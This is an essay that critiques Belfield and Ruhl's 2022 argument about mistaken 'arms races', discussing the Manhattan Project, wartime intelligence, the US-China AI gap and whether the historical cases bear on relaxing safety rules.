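In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl described the German bomb and the missile gap as races that American experts joined by mistake and later regretted. They argued that the harm was more than financial, because without the American bomb project the Soviet Union couldn't have stolen its secrets and built its own bomb so quickly. They warned that AI might be especially prone to such mistakes, because software is harder to verify than weapons and a country can fake progress. They asked governments to gather better intelligence about their rivals and assess it soberly, without becoming complacent.

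One reply is that they chose two false alarms, while the Soviet test of 1949 would have supported the opposite warning. But the strongest reply starts from their concession that American scientists were "surely right" to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. If so, Germany's lack of a bomb doesn't show that the scientists chose badly. A government facing the same evidence should make the same choice, even though that choice might again prove unnecessary.

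Belfield and Ruhl can rightly answer that better intelligence would have changed the choice, but in early 1944 Groves had a good British assessment and still wouldn't rely on it. Intelligence would have helped more if he had said in advance what evidence would convince him.

Their own remarks about AI have held up only in part. They called some warnings of an "AI gap" with China frothy and pointed to the strength of the United States and its allies in chips, research and talent. The advantage in chips has lasted. But they wrote four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by 2026 independent testers found Chinese models only months behind American ones. A reader who took their scepticism as a forecast would have been surprised, as the CIA was in 1949.

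The reply from 1942 supports building something quickly when a rival might get it first, but it gives less support for removing a safety rule. In seven of the eight cases, the policy question was mostly how many weapons to build or how much to spend. Only the Fifth Generation case involved loosening a law, and it was a competition law. None of the eight shows what happens when a country drops a safety rule because it fears a rival and the fear turns out to be false.
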